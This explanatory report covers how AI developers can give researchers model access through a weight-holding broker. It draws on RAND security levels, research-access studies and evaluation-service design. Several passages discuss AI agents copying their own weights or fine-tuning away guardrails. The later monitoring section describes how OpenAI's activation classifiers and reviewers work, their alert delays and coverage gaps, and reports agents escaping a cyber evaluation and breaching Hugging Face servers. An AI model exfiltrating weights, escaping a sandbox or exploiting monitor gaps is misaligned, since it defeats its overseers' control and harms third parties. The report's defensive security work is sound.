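# Giving researchers access to frontier models without giving them the weights

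## Why research jobs load model weights, and what a broker changes

With brokered access, researchers at an AI developer use a model through a service that holds its weights, instead of loading the weights into their own programs. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model. Running a model is called inference. A language model turns text into numbers, combines them with its weights through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a score for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training sets the weights. A program repeatedly runs the model on examples, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. At intervals the program saves the weights to disk, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint.

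Anyone who has a model's weights and knows how to run them can use the model without its developer. Developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, therefore have good reason to guard the weights. But much research software is written to load the weights directly. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research institute RAND, notes that popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) provides full access to the weights.

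### One experiment, from script to GPU

Suppose a researcher wants to know what happens inside a model when a question contains a false statement. She plans to run 10,000 questions and record the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to its answer, at one layer. Her script names a checkpoint, lists the questions and says where to save the results. She submits it to a scheduler, the program that assigns a cluster's machines to jobs. The scheduler finds free GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic, and starts the script under a job credential, the identity that determines which data and services the job can reach. The job often runs with her own permissions or her team's.

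The job already has permission to read the weights, but it only reads them at the line that loads the model. There it requests the checkpoint files, and the storage system checks that the job's credential allows access, then sends them. Encrypting the files on disk changes little, because a key server makes much the same check and then releases the key; otherwise the experiment could not run. The job now has the decrypted weights in its own memory, as ordinary arrays of numbers. It moves them to the GPUs, runs the questions through the model and saves the activations.

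The permission covers far more than the experiment needs. If the layer produces 16,000 numbers per question, at two bytes each, the results come to 320 MB. A model with one trillion parameters (individual weights), also at two bytes each, takes up 2 TB, about 6,000 times as much. The function that writes activations to disk can also write the weights.

A GPU with 80 GB of memory holds 4% of a 2 TB checkpoint, so the job needs at least 25 GPUs, each loading its own part under the same credential. Yet the whole checkpoint fits on a portable drive, and a connection of 1 GB per second can copy it in about 33 minutes. A thief may not need all of it. RAND pointed out that models still perform decently when each weight keeps only 4 bits, which reduces 2 TB to 500 GB. Many models also consist of separate "experts", only some of which run for a given token, and RAND thought that a quarter of such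 a model, or 125 GB of the 500 GB version, might already provide dangerous capabilities. RAND advised assuming that the effective size of the weights is at most a tenth of their size in memory.

### The same experiment through a broker

A broker is a service that holds the weights and carries out permitted operations for jobs that cannot read them. If the researcher uses one, her script replaces the checkpoint path with the broker's address and a request that specifies the model, the questions, and the layer whose activations she wants. The scheduler starts the job as before, but the job's credential now grants access to the broker instead of the checkpoint store. If someone adds a line that tries to load the weights, the storage system denies access.

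Inside the broker, a front end receives the request, checks whether the credential permits this operation on this model, and logs the request. A separate worker process, with its own GPUs and its own credential, has already loaded the checkpoint. The worker runs the questions through the model, and the front end returns the 320 MB of activations to the research job.

Only the worker still holds decrypted weights. Research jobs no longer have raw weight access, which is the ability to read the weights from storage or memory. The worker has it, and so do the people who can change the worker's code, deploy it or administer its machines. (Enclaves, which are hardware-protected environments, can in principle shut out even the administrator.) The developer gains more if that group is much smaller than the group of researchers who had access before, and if the worker's code is short and stable enough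 for someone to review properly. Researchers lose some freedom because they can request only the operations that the broker offers.

### Copying, unrecorded use and unrecorded training

The risk that gets the most attention is that a job copies the weights and sends them out of the company, which the developer cannot undo. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites are about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), Nevo, the first author of the RAND report, explained why a copy is so valuable. The thief avoids a training bill of at least hundreds of millions of dollars and pays only for inference, which at the time cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief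 can also run the model outside the developer's monitored interface and use fine-tuning (a short round of further training) to remove the guardrails that the developer trained in.

A job that has loaded the weights can also run the model without leaving a record, even if the weights stay where they are. It can answer any prompt in its own process, without passing the prompts or answers through any other system. A cap on outgoing data would do little to prevent this, since a million tokens of text is only a few megabytes. The developer would then not know what its own model was doing on its own machines. RAND's benchmark for resisting insiders includes a rule against such use, which is that a sufficiently capable model should have no separate interface that bypasses the monitoring.

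The same job can train the model without leaving a record. It already has the weights and the GPUs, so training takes only some data and a few more lines of code. The result is a set of derived weights, a new model that may have lost its guardrails or may behave differently in ways nobody wrote down. If the job saves it under an innocent name, colleagues may later use it in good faith. Investigators who find the file will know that someone trained the model, but they may have no way to find out what data was used.

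A broker prevents copying by withholding the weight files. It makes use and training visible only if it keeps a log that the research job cannot edit. Without a log, the risks from use and training stay roughly the same.

All three apply to human insiders, who may act for money, under threat or out of conviction. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris a calculation for copying. Suppose a chief executive is 98% sure that any given employee won't leak the weights. If 50 such employees can read them, the chance that none leaks is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36% (Nevo said 37%). With 20 employees, it is 67%. The 98% is illustrative, and the calculation assumes that employees act independently, but it shows how quickly the risk of a leak grows as more people get access. An outsider who steals an employee's login also gets that employee's access, so the number of people with access matters even if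 all of them are honest.

They apply equally to AI agents, models that carry out a task on their own by writing code, running it and reading the results. The scheduler runs an agent's research code under a job credential, as it would a person's. If the credential grants read access to a checkpoint, which may well hold the agent's own weights, the agent can copy it, start an unlogged instance of the model or fine-tune one without breaking in. It might do so because training left it with aims that its developer did not intend, because it followed instructions that an attacker planted in a file, or because it misread the task. Nevo's assumption of independence looks weaker here, because a thousand agents that run on one model share its flaws, and whatever misleads one could mislead many.

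Personnel measures also transfer poorly to agents. The insider programme that RAND describes includes background checks, screening every six months for those with access to the weights, and signed statements about the consequences of a breach. None of these has an obvious counterpart for an agent, but a credential without read access to the checkpoint restrains a person and an agent in the same way.

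### RAND's recommendations and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and drew up a list of urgent priorities. It asked developers to centralise all copies of the weights on a limited number of access-controlled and monitored systems, authorise fewer people to access the weights, and harden model interfaces against weight theft. RAND judged most of the list feasible within about a year and said that frontier developers had not yet fully implemented it.

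In practice, centralising the weights comes first, because one forgotten copy on a weaker server defeats the protections everywhere else. *Security*, an undated talk published by FAR.AI, mentions that weights sometimes still sit on researchers' own hardware and laptops. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to something like the low tens, and others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND thought that more constrained interfaces ease this conflict considerably. If most researchers can do their work without reading the weights, losing permission to read them hinders them less. RAND's report also stated that most uses of the weights do not require flexible read access, and the case for a broker depends on that premise.

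The report sorts defences into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attacks that a system at that level can probably withstand.

| Level | Attackers it should thwart | Main demands on access to weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access control and an access log |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights only on servers, strong encryption, logs of all sensitive interactions |
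| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | No direct reading of weights, few central copies, hardened interfaces |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level institutions | Physically separate storage, output limits in hardware, specialised hardware at every external interface |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation, except for production use |

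For research, the important step is from SL2 to SL3. SL2's threat model excludes insiders, and the benchmark allows researchers to make untracked copies on other internal servers if those copies meet the same security rules. A company can therefore reach SL2 while hundreds of research jobs load checkpoints. It cannot reach SL3 this way, because SL3 bars even authorised users from reading any copy of the weights directly and requires every interface to meet at least one approved constraint, for which RAND offers three models.

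A broker follows RAND's first access model, in which researchers use services that a security team has reviewed and certified as hard to abuse for extracting the weights. An ordinary inference service takes in text and returns tokens or logits (the scores for possible next tokens). RAND warns that a service can leak the weights even if it contains no code that copies them. For example, if it returns the single weight at a given position, a user can call it repeatedly until they have every weight. RAND's second model lets researchers run arbitrary code next to the weights but caps outgoing data (an egress limit). The third puts them in a room with an isolated network and allows no devices in or out. The benchmark allows 100 people the capped access and 50 the isolated room. Only 20 may make copies, and each copy of the full weights needs approval from several people, including a senior executive.

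These figures are expert judgements, and RAND says its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more at each higher level.

In RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend the scheme to the techniques and know-how behind AI systems, and rename the 2024 levels "weight security levels" to distinguish them from the new ones. They argue that weights can be kept on a few secured servers, while insights spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A broker mainly helps protect the weights, because a researcher who cannot read them still knows how her team trains its models.

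The 2024 report called SL5 "currently not possible", but RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design for SL5 facilities that RAND says developers could build today with proven technologies. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the new design is for running trained models and accepts limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, which by RAND's account limit its general use. Fixed software suits research poorly, because researchers keep wanting operations that nobody planned for. Outside RAND, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have begun to turn SL5, the top level, into a standard for AI data centres in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). They want the standard to be updateable and to reduce productivity as little as possible.

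### What a broker leaves open

A broker controls access to the weights but not what happens to the model's output. If an agent uses a model through the broker to write an attack on another company's network, the broker returns those tokens like any others, and whether the attack goes ahead depends on the agent's tools and permissions. The log may help investigators later, and a filter on requests may catch some cases, but these are separate safeguards with their own failure rates. RAND's 2024 report likewise excludes misuse of legitimate interfaces from its scope.

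A broker also doesn't protect the weights from someone who takes over the broker itself. Anyone who changes the worker's code or steals its credential can read every checkpoint the worker can read, and anyone who controls the front end may be able to switch off the log. RAND's SL3 measures are suited to this risk. Under them, at least two people approve each change to sensitive code, the code that touches the weights stays simple and uses as little outside software as possible, and the security team regularly compares the running system with a trusted reference copy. Limiting outside software may be the hardest of these. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that machine-learning infrastructure is "shockingly insecure" compared with other software, that GPU firmware usually goes unaudited, and that the documentation for some widely used tools warns against running them in a secure environment. A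 team that builds its broker from those tools brings their flaws into the one place that now holds all the weights.

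## Sorting experiments by what they must do to the model

A broker is easier to secure if it offers few operations, so a developer needs to know which operations its research uses. Listing what each experiment does to the model, project by project, is more reliable than judging by existing scripts or team names. A script that only asks the model questions loads the checkpoint in the same way as one that rewrites a layer. Team names don't help much because interpretability researchers also run plain question-and-answer tests and evaluators sometimes fine-tune.

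### The ladder of operations

Eight operations cover nearly all research on a language model. The table lists them roughly in order of how much access to the model a service has to give. All the examples come from research on how a model handles questions that contain a false statement.

| Operation | Example |
|---|---|
| Sample text | Count how often the answer repeats the falsehood |
| Read token probabilities | Compare the probabilities of "true" and "false" as the next word |
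| Read activations | Train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from one layer whether the statement is false |
| Change activations | Suppress the pattern the probe found and see whether the answers change |
| Obtain gradients | Calculate which parts of the model would most affect the answer if they changed slightly |
| Update weights | Fine-tune the model to correct false statements |
| Read weights | Analyse the structure of one layer's weight matrix |
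| Change the code that runs the model | Replace the attention calculation with a new one |

The last operation includes the one before it, since code that runs the model can also write out its weights. The other operations don't always include the ones before them. A service can update the weights using gradients that it never shows the researcher. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, point out that a researcher may be able to train a probe without seeing the exact activations, or switch off part of a model without knowing its original values. It is therefore better to record every operation a project needs than only the highest one.

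The procedure for a single project has four steps:

1. Find every line of the script that touches the model, and write down the operation.
2. Ask whether the researcher needs the raw numbers or only something calculated from them. If a service could do the calculation, write down the smaller request.
3. Note which model the project uses and how much data comes back.
4. Compare the list with what the service offers. If something is missing, ask whether a weaker model would answer the research question. Grant raw weight access only if it would not.

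The second step changes more classifications than one might expect. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees described searching through weight matrices for the one to edit so that the model would answer a question differently. A script for this looks like a clear case of reading weights. But the interviewee said that the team never actually read them off, and could have named a question, a desired answer and an algorithm for the service to run. (The interviewee added that such a service would still give away a lot about the model's architecture.)

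The third step matters because projects that use the same operation can differ so much in size that a service built for a small one may be useless for a large one. The example in the previous section returned 320 MB of activations from one layer. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes collecting one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens, which took up about 33 TB after compression, some 100,000 times as much. Goodfire needed them to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates activations into more readable features.

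Writers on outside evaluation often use a coarser scale of black-box, grey-box and white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes both token probabilities and fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box, and gradients and full access to activations as white-box. This scale may be enough for negotiating with an evaluator, but it is too coarse for designing a broker, because returning a probability and training a new model require quite different services. Charnock and colleagues note that an interface can also provide white-box access, although the term is easy to mistake for possession of the weights.

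### Bucknall and Trager's study of access needs

Bucknall and Trager studied what outside safety researchers need from closed models. Their taxonomy has 19 forms of access in five categories: sampling, fine-tuning, inspecting internals, modifying internals, and "meta". The first four correspond closely to the ladder. The meta category covers training data, information about the model, snapshots from different stages of training, and families of related models. The ladder has no rung for this category, but researchers need snapshots and smaller relatives to work on a weaker model.

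They then examined 66 safety papers. They began with work that five AI organisations had published since 2020, added papers that cited it, and stopped collecting in April 2023. Twenty-five of the papers were about interpretability, 19 about alignment (making models do what users want), 15 about evaluation and 7 about robustness to attacks and unfamiliar inputs.

The access needed differed by research area. Evaluation papers usually needed little more than sampling and a family of models to compare, and 5 of the 15 worked entirely through an API, a programming interface to a model that someone else runs. None of the alignment papers worked entirely through an API, and almost three quarters of them fine-tuned a model. Interpretability papers used model internals the most, and used activations slightly more than other parts. Robustness papers relied on fine-tuning and token probabilities, and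 Bucknall and Trager also listed gradients among that area's needs, but seven papers is a small sample.

These counts show what access researchers used, which may be more than they needed. Researchers at companies wrote 37 of the papers, and 26 of these studied only models the researchers could access internally. Because they could easily use the weights, they had little reason to find out whether an API would have been enough.

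Several of the 12 interviewees thought that sampling alone still allowed useful evaluation, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most third-party evaluations still use black-box access. For interpretability, one interviewee said that "you'd need everything", including full access to the code, and that an API might work in future but did not yet. Another thought that some methods could map what happens inside a model without revealing the exact numbers. Only two of the 12 worked mainly on interpretability, so the interviews can't settle the disagreement.

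Bucknall and Trager looked only at safety research, mostly with outsiders in mind, so their sample also leaves out much of what an AI company does. It doesn't cover research on pretraining (the long first stage of training), faster inference or better optimisers (the algorithms that adjust weights during training). This work often runs on the machines that hold the weights.

### Shlegeris's argument about research inside companies

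Buck Shlegeris took up the wider question in October 2025, in Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control*. Redwood is a nonprofit that studies how to use AI safely even if the AI is trying to cause harm. Shlegeris was responding to Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines that lets users fine-tune a model without holding its weights. He disclosed that Redwood had early access to Tinker in exchange for bug reports and the use of its name in the announcement.

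His "informed guess" was that, among researchers at frontier developers whose work involves fine-tuning, 90% do it with scripts that run on machines with access to the weights. He cites no survey or access records. He thinks a large fraction of researchers at these developers fine-tune, but not all of them. The 90% describes how those who fine-tune work now and is not an estimate of how much research could move to a service.

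He sorts research by what it requires. Most work on algorithms for reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results), on new training environments and on how training changes a model's personality could be done through a service like Tinker. Other work needs closer access to a model, but the model need not be dangerous. He puts pretraining research and the study of new optimisers in this group, as well as performance engineering, since early checkpoints are usually enough for it. He adds quantisation (storing each weight with fewer bits) with a "maybe", since researchers may have to test it on the model they plan to deploy. The main exception is interpretability.

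Shlegeris concludes that the majority of research and engineering at AI companies, perhaps the vast majority, might be possible without access to the weights of powerful models. His argument depends heavily on which models count as "powerful". He suggests treating weights as dangerous if the model is more capable than any available "today", which meant October 2025. A developer that adopts his test has to choose a new threshold and keep revising it. He also doesn't say whether "majority" refers to projects, people or computing time, and the share could be quite different for each.

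The objection he takes most seriously is that a training service may be less efficient. It adds trips across the network and gives researchers less freedom to optimise their code, but it can also save computation by processing several users' requests together, and he doesn't know which effect is larger. He also accepts that a researcher might misuse the service to train harmful behaviour into a model without the monitors noticing. But he thinks the service would be a big improvement even if 10% of researchers still needed the weights, because the security team could concentrate on them.

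The interpretability exception may be smaller than Shlegeris assumed. A LessWrong forum comment on *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* suggested that a significant majority of interpretability work on frontier models requires only saving the residual stream and adding to it. The residual stream is the running set of numbers that each layer of a model reads and adds to. This is one person's impression, but if it is right, a developer that adds activation access to its broker could use it to support most of the work Shlegeris left out.

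### When a weaker model will do

If the service can't support a project, a smaller model or an early checkpoint might still answer the project's question. The researcher can then load those weights freely, provided the model is weak enough that theft or unrecorded use wouldn't matter. A developer should judge this by measured capability rather than by how far training has progressed, because an early checkpoint of a new model may already outperform last year's best.

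How well this works depends on the research question. Performance engineering is the easiest case, because a model's speed depends mostly on the size of its arrays and much less on the values in them, and an early checkpoint has arrays of the right size.

Research on how to build and train models is harder, but the evidence is fairly encouraging. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, cite a case in which developers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found regular scaling in models as small as 4 million parameters, but only after very thorough tuning. They could not see the pattern with 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, and they needed 256 to estimate it accurately.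 Their largest test model had only 268 million parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. They also expect research on training data to need different techniques.

Substitution is most likely to fail in experiments on behaviour. Lourie and colleagues cite a finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably, and *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that trends can differ dramatically between experiments that use the same training text and the same task. If a behaviour appears only above a certain size, researchers can't study it in a smaller model. Seven of Bucknall and Trager's 12 interviewees raised this problem. One wanted to study how models keep track of variables ("let X denote sunflowers"), which GPT-4 did easily but the open models available in 2023 struggled to do. Open models have improved since then, but they will lack newer behaviours.

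In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether models notice when an experimenter inserts a concept into their activations. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, generally did best, though the trends were complex and depended on post-training. A researcher who tried this only on a small model might wrongly conclude that language models can't do it. However, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a post titled "Small models can introspect, too", so some small models may also be able to do it.

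*Position* (2025), which argues that frontier developers should have to release small "analog" versions of their models, is much more optimistic. It cites evidence that interventions transfer between models, and claims that methods such as LoRA and distillation can compress trillion-parameter models with a capability loss of under 2%. The compression claim is hard to accept as it stands, because LoRA doesn't compress the model. It trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original model at full size.

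König and colleagues point out that experiments on small models alone cannot show whether their results hold for large ones. A project that uses a weaker model should therefore reserve a final test on the strong one, through the broker if it offers the necessary operation, or otherwise in a short supervised job with raw weight access.

### An invented portfolio of 100 projects

The following numbers are invented to show how the procedure works. A developer has 100 projects that all currently load the weights of its strongest model. Its first broker lets researchers sample text, read token probabilities and update weights. Each project appears once in the table, under the operation it needs that is hardest for a service to provide.

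| Hardest operation | Projects | A weaker model would do | Raw access, first broker | Raw access, with activations added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample text | 30 | not needed | 0 | 0 |
| Read token probabilities | 8 | not needed | 0 | 0 |
| Update weights | 27 | not needed | 0 | 0 |
| Read activations | 9 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Change activations | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Obtain gradients | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Read weights | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
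| Change the running code | 14 | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **100** | **19** | **16** | **7** |

The first broker can take 65 projects. Of the other 35, 19 can use a weaker model, and 16 still need raw access to the strongest one.

The developer then lets researchers read and change activations through the broker. All 15 activation projects move to it, which brings the broker's total to 80 projects and reduces the number with raw access from 16 to 7. The change improves security, and it also improves the research, because six of the 15 projects had been using a weaker model and can now study the one they care about.

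Suppose the interpretability team runs every project that needs activations, gradients or weight reading, plus three that only sample text, for a total of 24. Granting access by team would give the weights to all 24 projects, while granting it by operation would give them to only four.

The effect on security depends more on how many people can read the weights than on the number of projects. If each project has three researchers and nobody works on more than one, 300 people can read the weights at the start, 48 after the first broker and 21 after the second change. If each person has a 98% chance of not leaking, Nevo's illustrative figure, the chance that nobody leaks rises from 0.2% to 38% and then to 65%.

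The column for weaker models is the least reliable, because it records judgements made before anyone has run the experiments. Thirteen projects still depend on those judgements after activation access arrives. If five of them need the strongest model, 12 projects and 36 people would have raw access, and the chance that nobody leaks would fall to 48%.

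## Running evaluations through an internal sampling service

In the invented portfolio, 38 of the 100 projects need only text or token probabilities from the strongest model, as do most evaluations. An internal sampling service can run them all. It works much like a public API, but it runs the developer's own jobs and offers options that ordinary customers don't get.

### One request, from credential to reply

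Suppose the researcher wants to know how often a new checkpoint repeats a false claim made in the question. When the scheduler starts her job, an identity server issues it a signed access token, a digital pass that names her, her project and the job. The token expires after an hour, and the job can renew it only while running. Someone who steals the token from a log file can therefore use it for at most an hour, and only for operations the project is allowed to perform.

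The job sends its first question along with the pass, the name of the checkpoint and a few settings, such as how much randomness to allow in choosing each word. The service's front end checks the pass against the project's permissions, which also limit how many tokens the project may use per day. It repeats this check for every request, so the security team can withdraw a permission during a run.

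Next, the front end selects the model version. The request should identify the checkpoint by a hash, a short fingerprint of the weight files that changes if any weight changes, because a label such as "latest" may later point to different weights. The version also has to specify the system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation), the number format, the serving software and the active safeguards, since these can also affect the answer.

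A worker that has already loaded this version adds the question to a batch with other users' requests. A GPU must read the weights from its memory to produce a token, and one read can serve dozens of requests at once. But a bug in the batching code could put one project's text into another project's reply.

Before returning the answer, the front end logs the job's identity, the model version, the settings, the question and the answer. It then sends the job the answer, the version's hash and a list of the safeguards that were active. The researcher should save the hash and the list with her results. Few people should be able to read the logs of sensitive evaluations, such as those on bioweapons.

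### What evaluators need beyond a public API

Some of the options that evaluators need are riskier than ordinary sampling, so the service should grant each one separately.

| Need | What the evaluator does with it | Permission required |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned checkpoint | Repeats or extends a test on exactly the same model | Use of one named version, released or not, until a set date |
| Version without safeguards | Measures what the model can do when nothing blocks it | Use of a restricted version for one project, with a second person's approval |
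| Control over the start of the reply | Tests how the model continues from words it did not choose | Prefilling, separate from ordinary sampling |
| Token probabilities | Measures how likely an answer is without drawing many samples | Scores for a limited number of tokens at each position |
| Long agent runs | Tests tasks that take hours or days | Tool use in an isolated environment, with monitoring of the whole run |
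| High throughput | Makes enough attempts for a precise result | A reserved quota |

Charnock and colleagues distinguish two ways to remove the safeguards. One is to switch off the classifiers that filter prompts and replies, and the other is to use a "helpful-only" model, which was never trained to refuse harmful requests. The service can switch off a classifier by changing a setting, but it has to host a helpful-only model as a separate checkpoint. Charnock and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator could use such a model to prepare a cyberattack, so permission to use one needs the closest control.

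Evaluators disagree about how much safeguards hinder their work. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, predicted that safeguards would contribute little to the gap between insiders' and outsiders' access. Several commenters disagreed. One reported that cyber safeguards had recently been "a huge issue" for research on controlling AI systems. Another, who develops methods at the evaluation organisation METR, thought the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable would seriously hamper METR's measurements of AI research ability if they always applied. According to the comments, METR had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards for its pre-release evaluation, while Apollo Research, another evaluator, had no version of Fable without the strict classifiers for AI research. These are individual accounts from people who do this work.

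Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's reply. An evaluator might begin an agent's reply with "I will now delete the logs" and see whether the model continues or corrects itself. A commenter on the same post listed prefilling, fine-tuning and access to internals as especially important for studying models rather than using them for other work. Prefilling needs its own permission because a reply that starts by agreeing to a harmful request often goes on to fulfil it, even if the model would otherwise have refused.

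Token probabilities can greatly reduce the number of samples an evaluation needs. If a model answers "true" 3% of the time, one request can return that figure, while an evaluator who counts replies needs about 4,500 replies to measure it to within half a percentage point. This method works less well for models that reason before they answer, because the probability of the final word depends on the reasoning before it.

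In a long agent run, the model's tools should operate inside the job's isolated environment, away from the worker that holds the weights. The job sends the result of each action back to the service as part of the next request. Long runs also fail in new ways. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited internal use of a long-running model had exposed failures that pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and restored it after adding monitoring of whole runs.

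### Four ways to get a wrong result

Someone may change the model version during an evaluation, for instance by updating the system prompt or pointing "latest" at a new checkpoint. The evaluator then unknowingly averages results from two models. She can detect a change of weights by comparing the version's hash on every reply. She can catch other changes by running a fixed set of questions at the start and end of the evaluation and comparing the token probabilities. An outside evaluator has to trust the hash the developer reports, unless the developer offers inference verification. Even if the version stays fixed throughout the evaluation, the developer may release a different one. Charnock and colleagues note that a model can change significantly during a 20-day evaluation. The evaluator should therefore repeat part of the test on the released version.

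Numerical precision causes smaller differences, which are harder to notice. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can affect its result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 if the computer adds from left to right, because it rounds 1,004 down each time. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds up to 1,010. The size of a batch can change the order in which a GPU adds numbers, so the model may score tokens slightly differently when it gets the same question an hour later. If two tokens are almost tied, this may change which one is chosen, and the rest of the reply then changes too.

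This usually adds only noise. A worker that stores the weights in a coarser number format is a bigger concern because it may make the model consistently worse at some tasks. To check for this, the evaluator can have the service score a fixed set of texts and compare the token probabilities with those from a reference run. If the differences are larger than batching normally produces, she should run part of the evaluation in both formats to see whether the result changes.

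A safeguard left on by mistake can make a dangerous model look harmless, because a blocked answer counts as a failed attempt. Before the evaluation starts, the evaluator should check that the safeguard is off by sending a few prompts it is known to block. After the evaluation, she should read a sample of the failed attempts, including the model's reasoning if she has access to it, to separate refusals from inability.

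Rate limits shrink the sample and can also bias it. The longest tasks are the most likely to hit a limit, and they are often the hardest, so dropping unfinished attempts will probably make the success rate too high. Counting them as failures may make it too low. To check for this, the evaluator can compare the number of attempts she planned, started and finished for each task.

### What a small quota does to a success rate

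Suppose an evaluator has five days to measure how often a model completes hacking tasks. Each attempt uses 2 million tokens, and her quota is 20,000 tokens a minute, so an attempt takes 100 minutes. If she runs the evaluation day and night, she can make 72 attempts, each at a different task. The model succeeds in 18 of them, or 25%.

For a success rate p and n independent attempts, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If a model succeeds on 25% of 72 attempts, the margin is 10 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 15% and 35%. A researcher with this result can't tell whether the model is better than a predecessor known to succeed 18% of the time. With ten times the quota and 720 different tasks, the margin falls to about 3 points. If the model still succeeded 25% of the time, she could be confident that it was better than its predecessor.

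Repeating the same tasks helps much less. If the true success rates vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, making 720 attempts by running each of the 72 tasks ten times only reduces the margin from 10 points to 7, because she still knows nothing about tasks outside her set.

Small samples are especially misleading when the model never succeeds. Zero successes in 72 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as high as about 4%. At that rate, an attacker who tried 100 similar targets would have a 98% chance of breaking into at least one. Zero successes in 720 attempts would lower the upper limit to about 0.4%.

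Outside testers already face this problem. In July 2026, Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that researchers often share a single rate-limited endpoint (the address they send requests to) with other testers. They quickly reach its usage caps and can't run large or thorough evaluations before release. Some testers also told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to test a model. Axios doesn't name these testers or say how many there were, but Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

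Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testing windows are short and access is limited because testers depend on companies' goodwill. Better engineering alone would not solve that. Inside a company, researchers who find the service too slow may instead run the model directly from the checkpoint, as long as they can still read it. A developer that wants them to use the service will have to give them enough capacity.

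An internal service could also make earlier testing easier. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo, argued in a post quoted by Axios that a misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal evaluations. If the service can host checkpoints during training, evaluators don't have to wait for a release candidate.

### Monitoring models that use tools

A sampling service also gives the developer a place to monitor its models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a multi-stage monitoring system. Activation classifiers, small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity, run at every sampled token. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use progressively more computing power and examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. The investigators look for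 unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A harmful run could therefore continue for an hour after it is first detected, even if OpenAI meets both targets.

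The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, a more capable model, it covers all inference with tools. OpenAI put the overhead at roughly 20% of the monitored inference compute, but said it varied substantially between workloads.

OpenAI revised the design within months. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reported in October that the most advanced reinforcement learning runs and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, now skip the activation classifiers because these are so sensitive. A model reviews that traffic directly, at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work. For other traffic, the reviewing model also checks a random 5% of what the classifiers clear, in case they missed something.

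According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a news report on the same update, the highest-priority alerts usually arrive within 15 minutes, but only alerts about frontier training can wake someone at night. Other workloads, which seem to include most evaluations, can trigger pages only during working hours. OpenAI was still working on a safeguard that would automatically pause a run if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

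This kind of monitoring only works if inference passes through a common service. Activations exist only inside the process that runs the model, so the classifier has to run there too. A research job that loads the weights itself can run without the classifier and without logging. OpenAI had similar gaps when it monitored its internal coding agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that less than 0.1% of traffic escaped monitoring, mainly in custom-built or local setups.

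A shared sampling service offers no protection if its monitor is off. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal cyber evaluation and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had run the evaluation without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. Diario TI reports that the monitors for misaligned behaviour were also off. When OpenAI later replayed the recorded behaviour with its new monitors on, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. Nobody outside OpenAI has published a validation of that test, but it suggests that the service should have separate settings for blocking and monitoring. An evaluator may need to switch off a classifier that blocks answers, but a monitor that only raises alerts can stay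 on because it doesn't change the answers.

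## Running interpretability experiments on a hosted model

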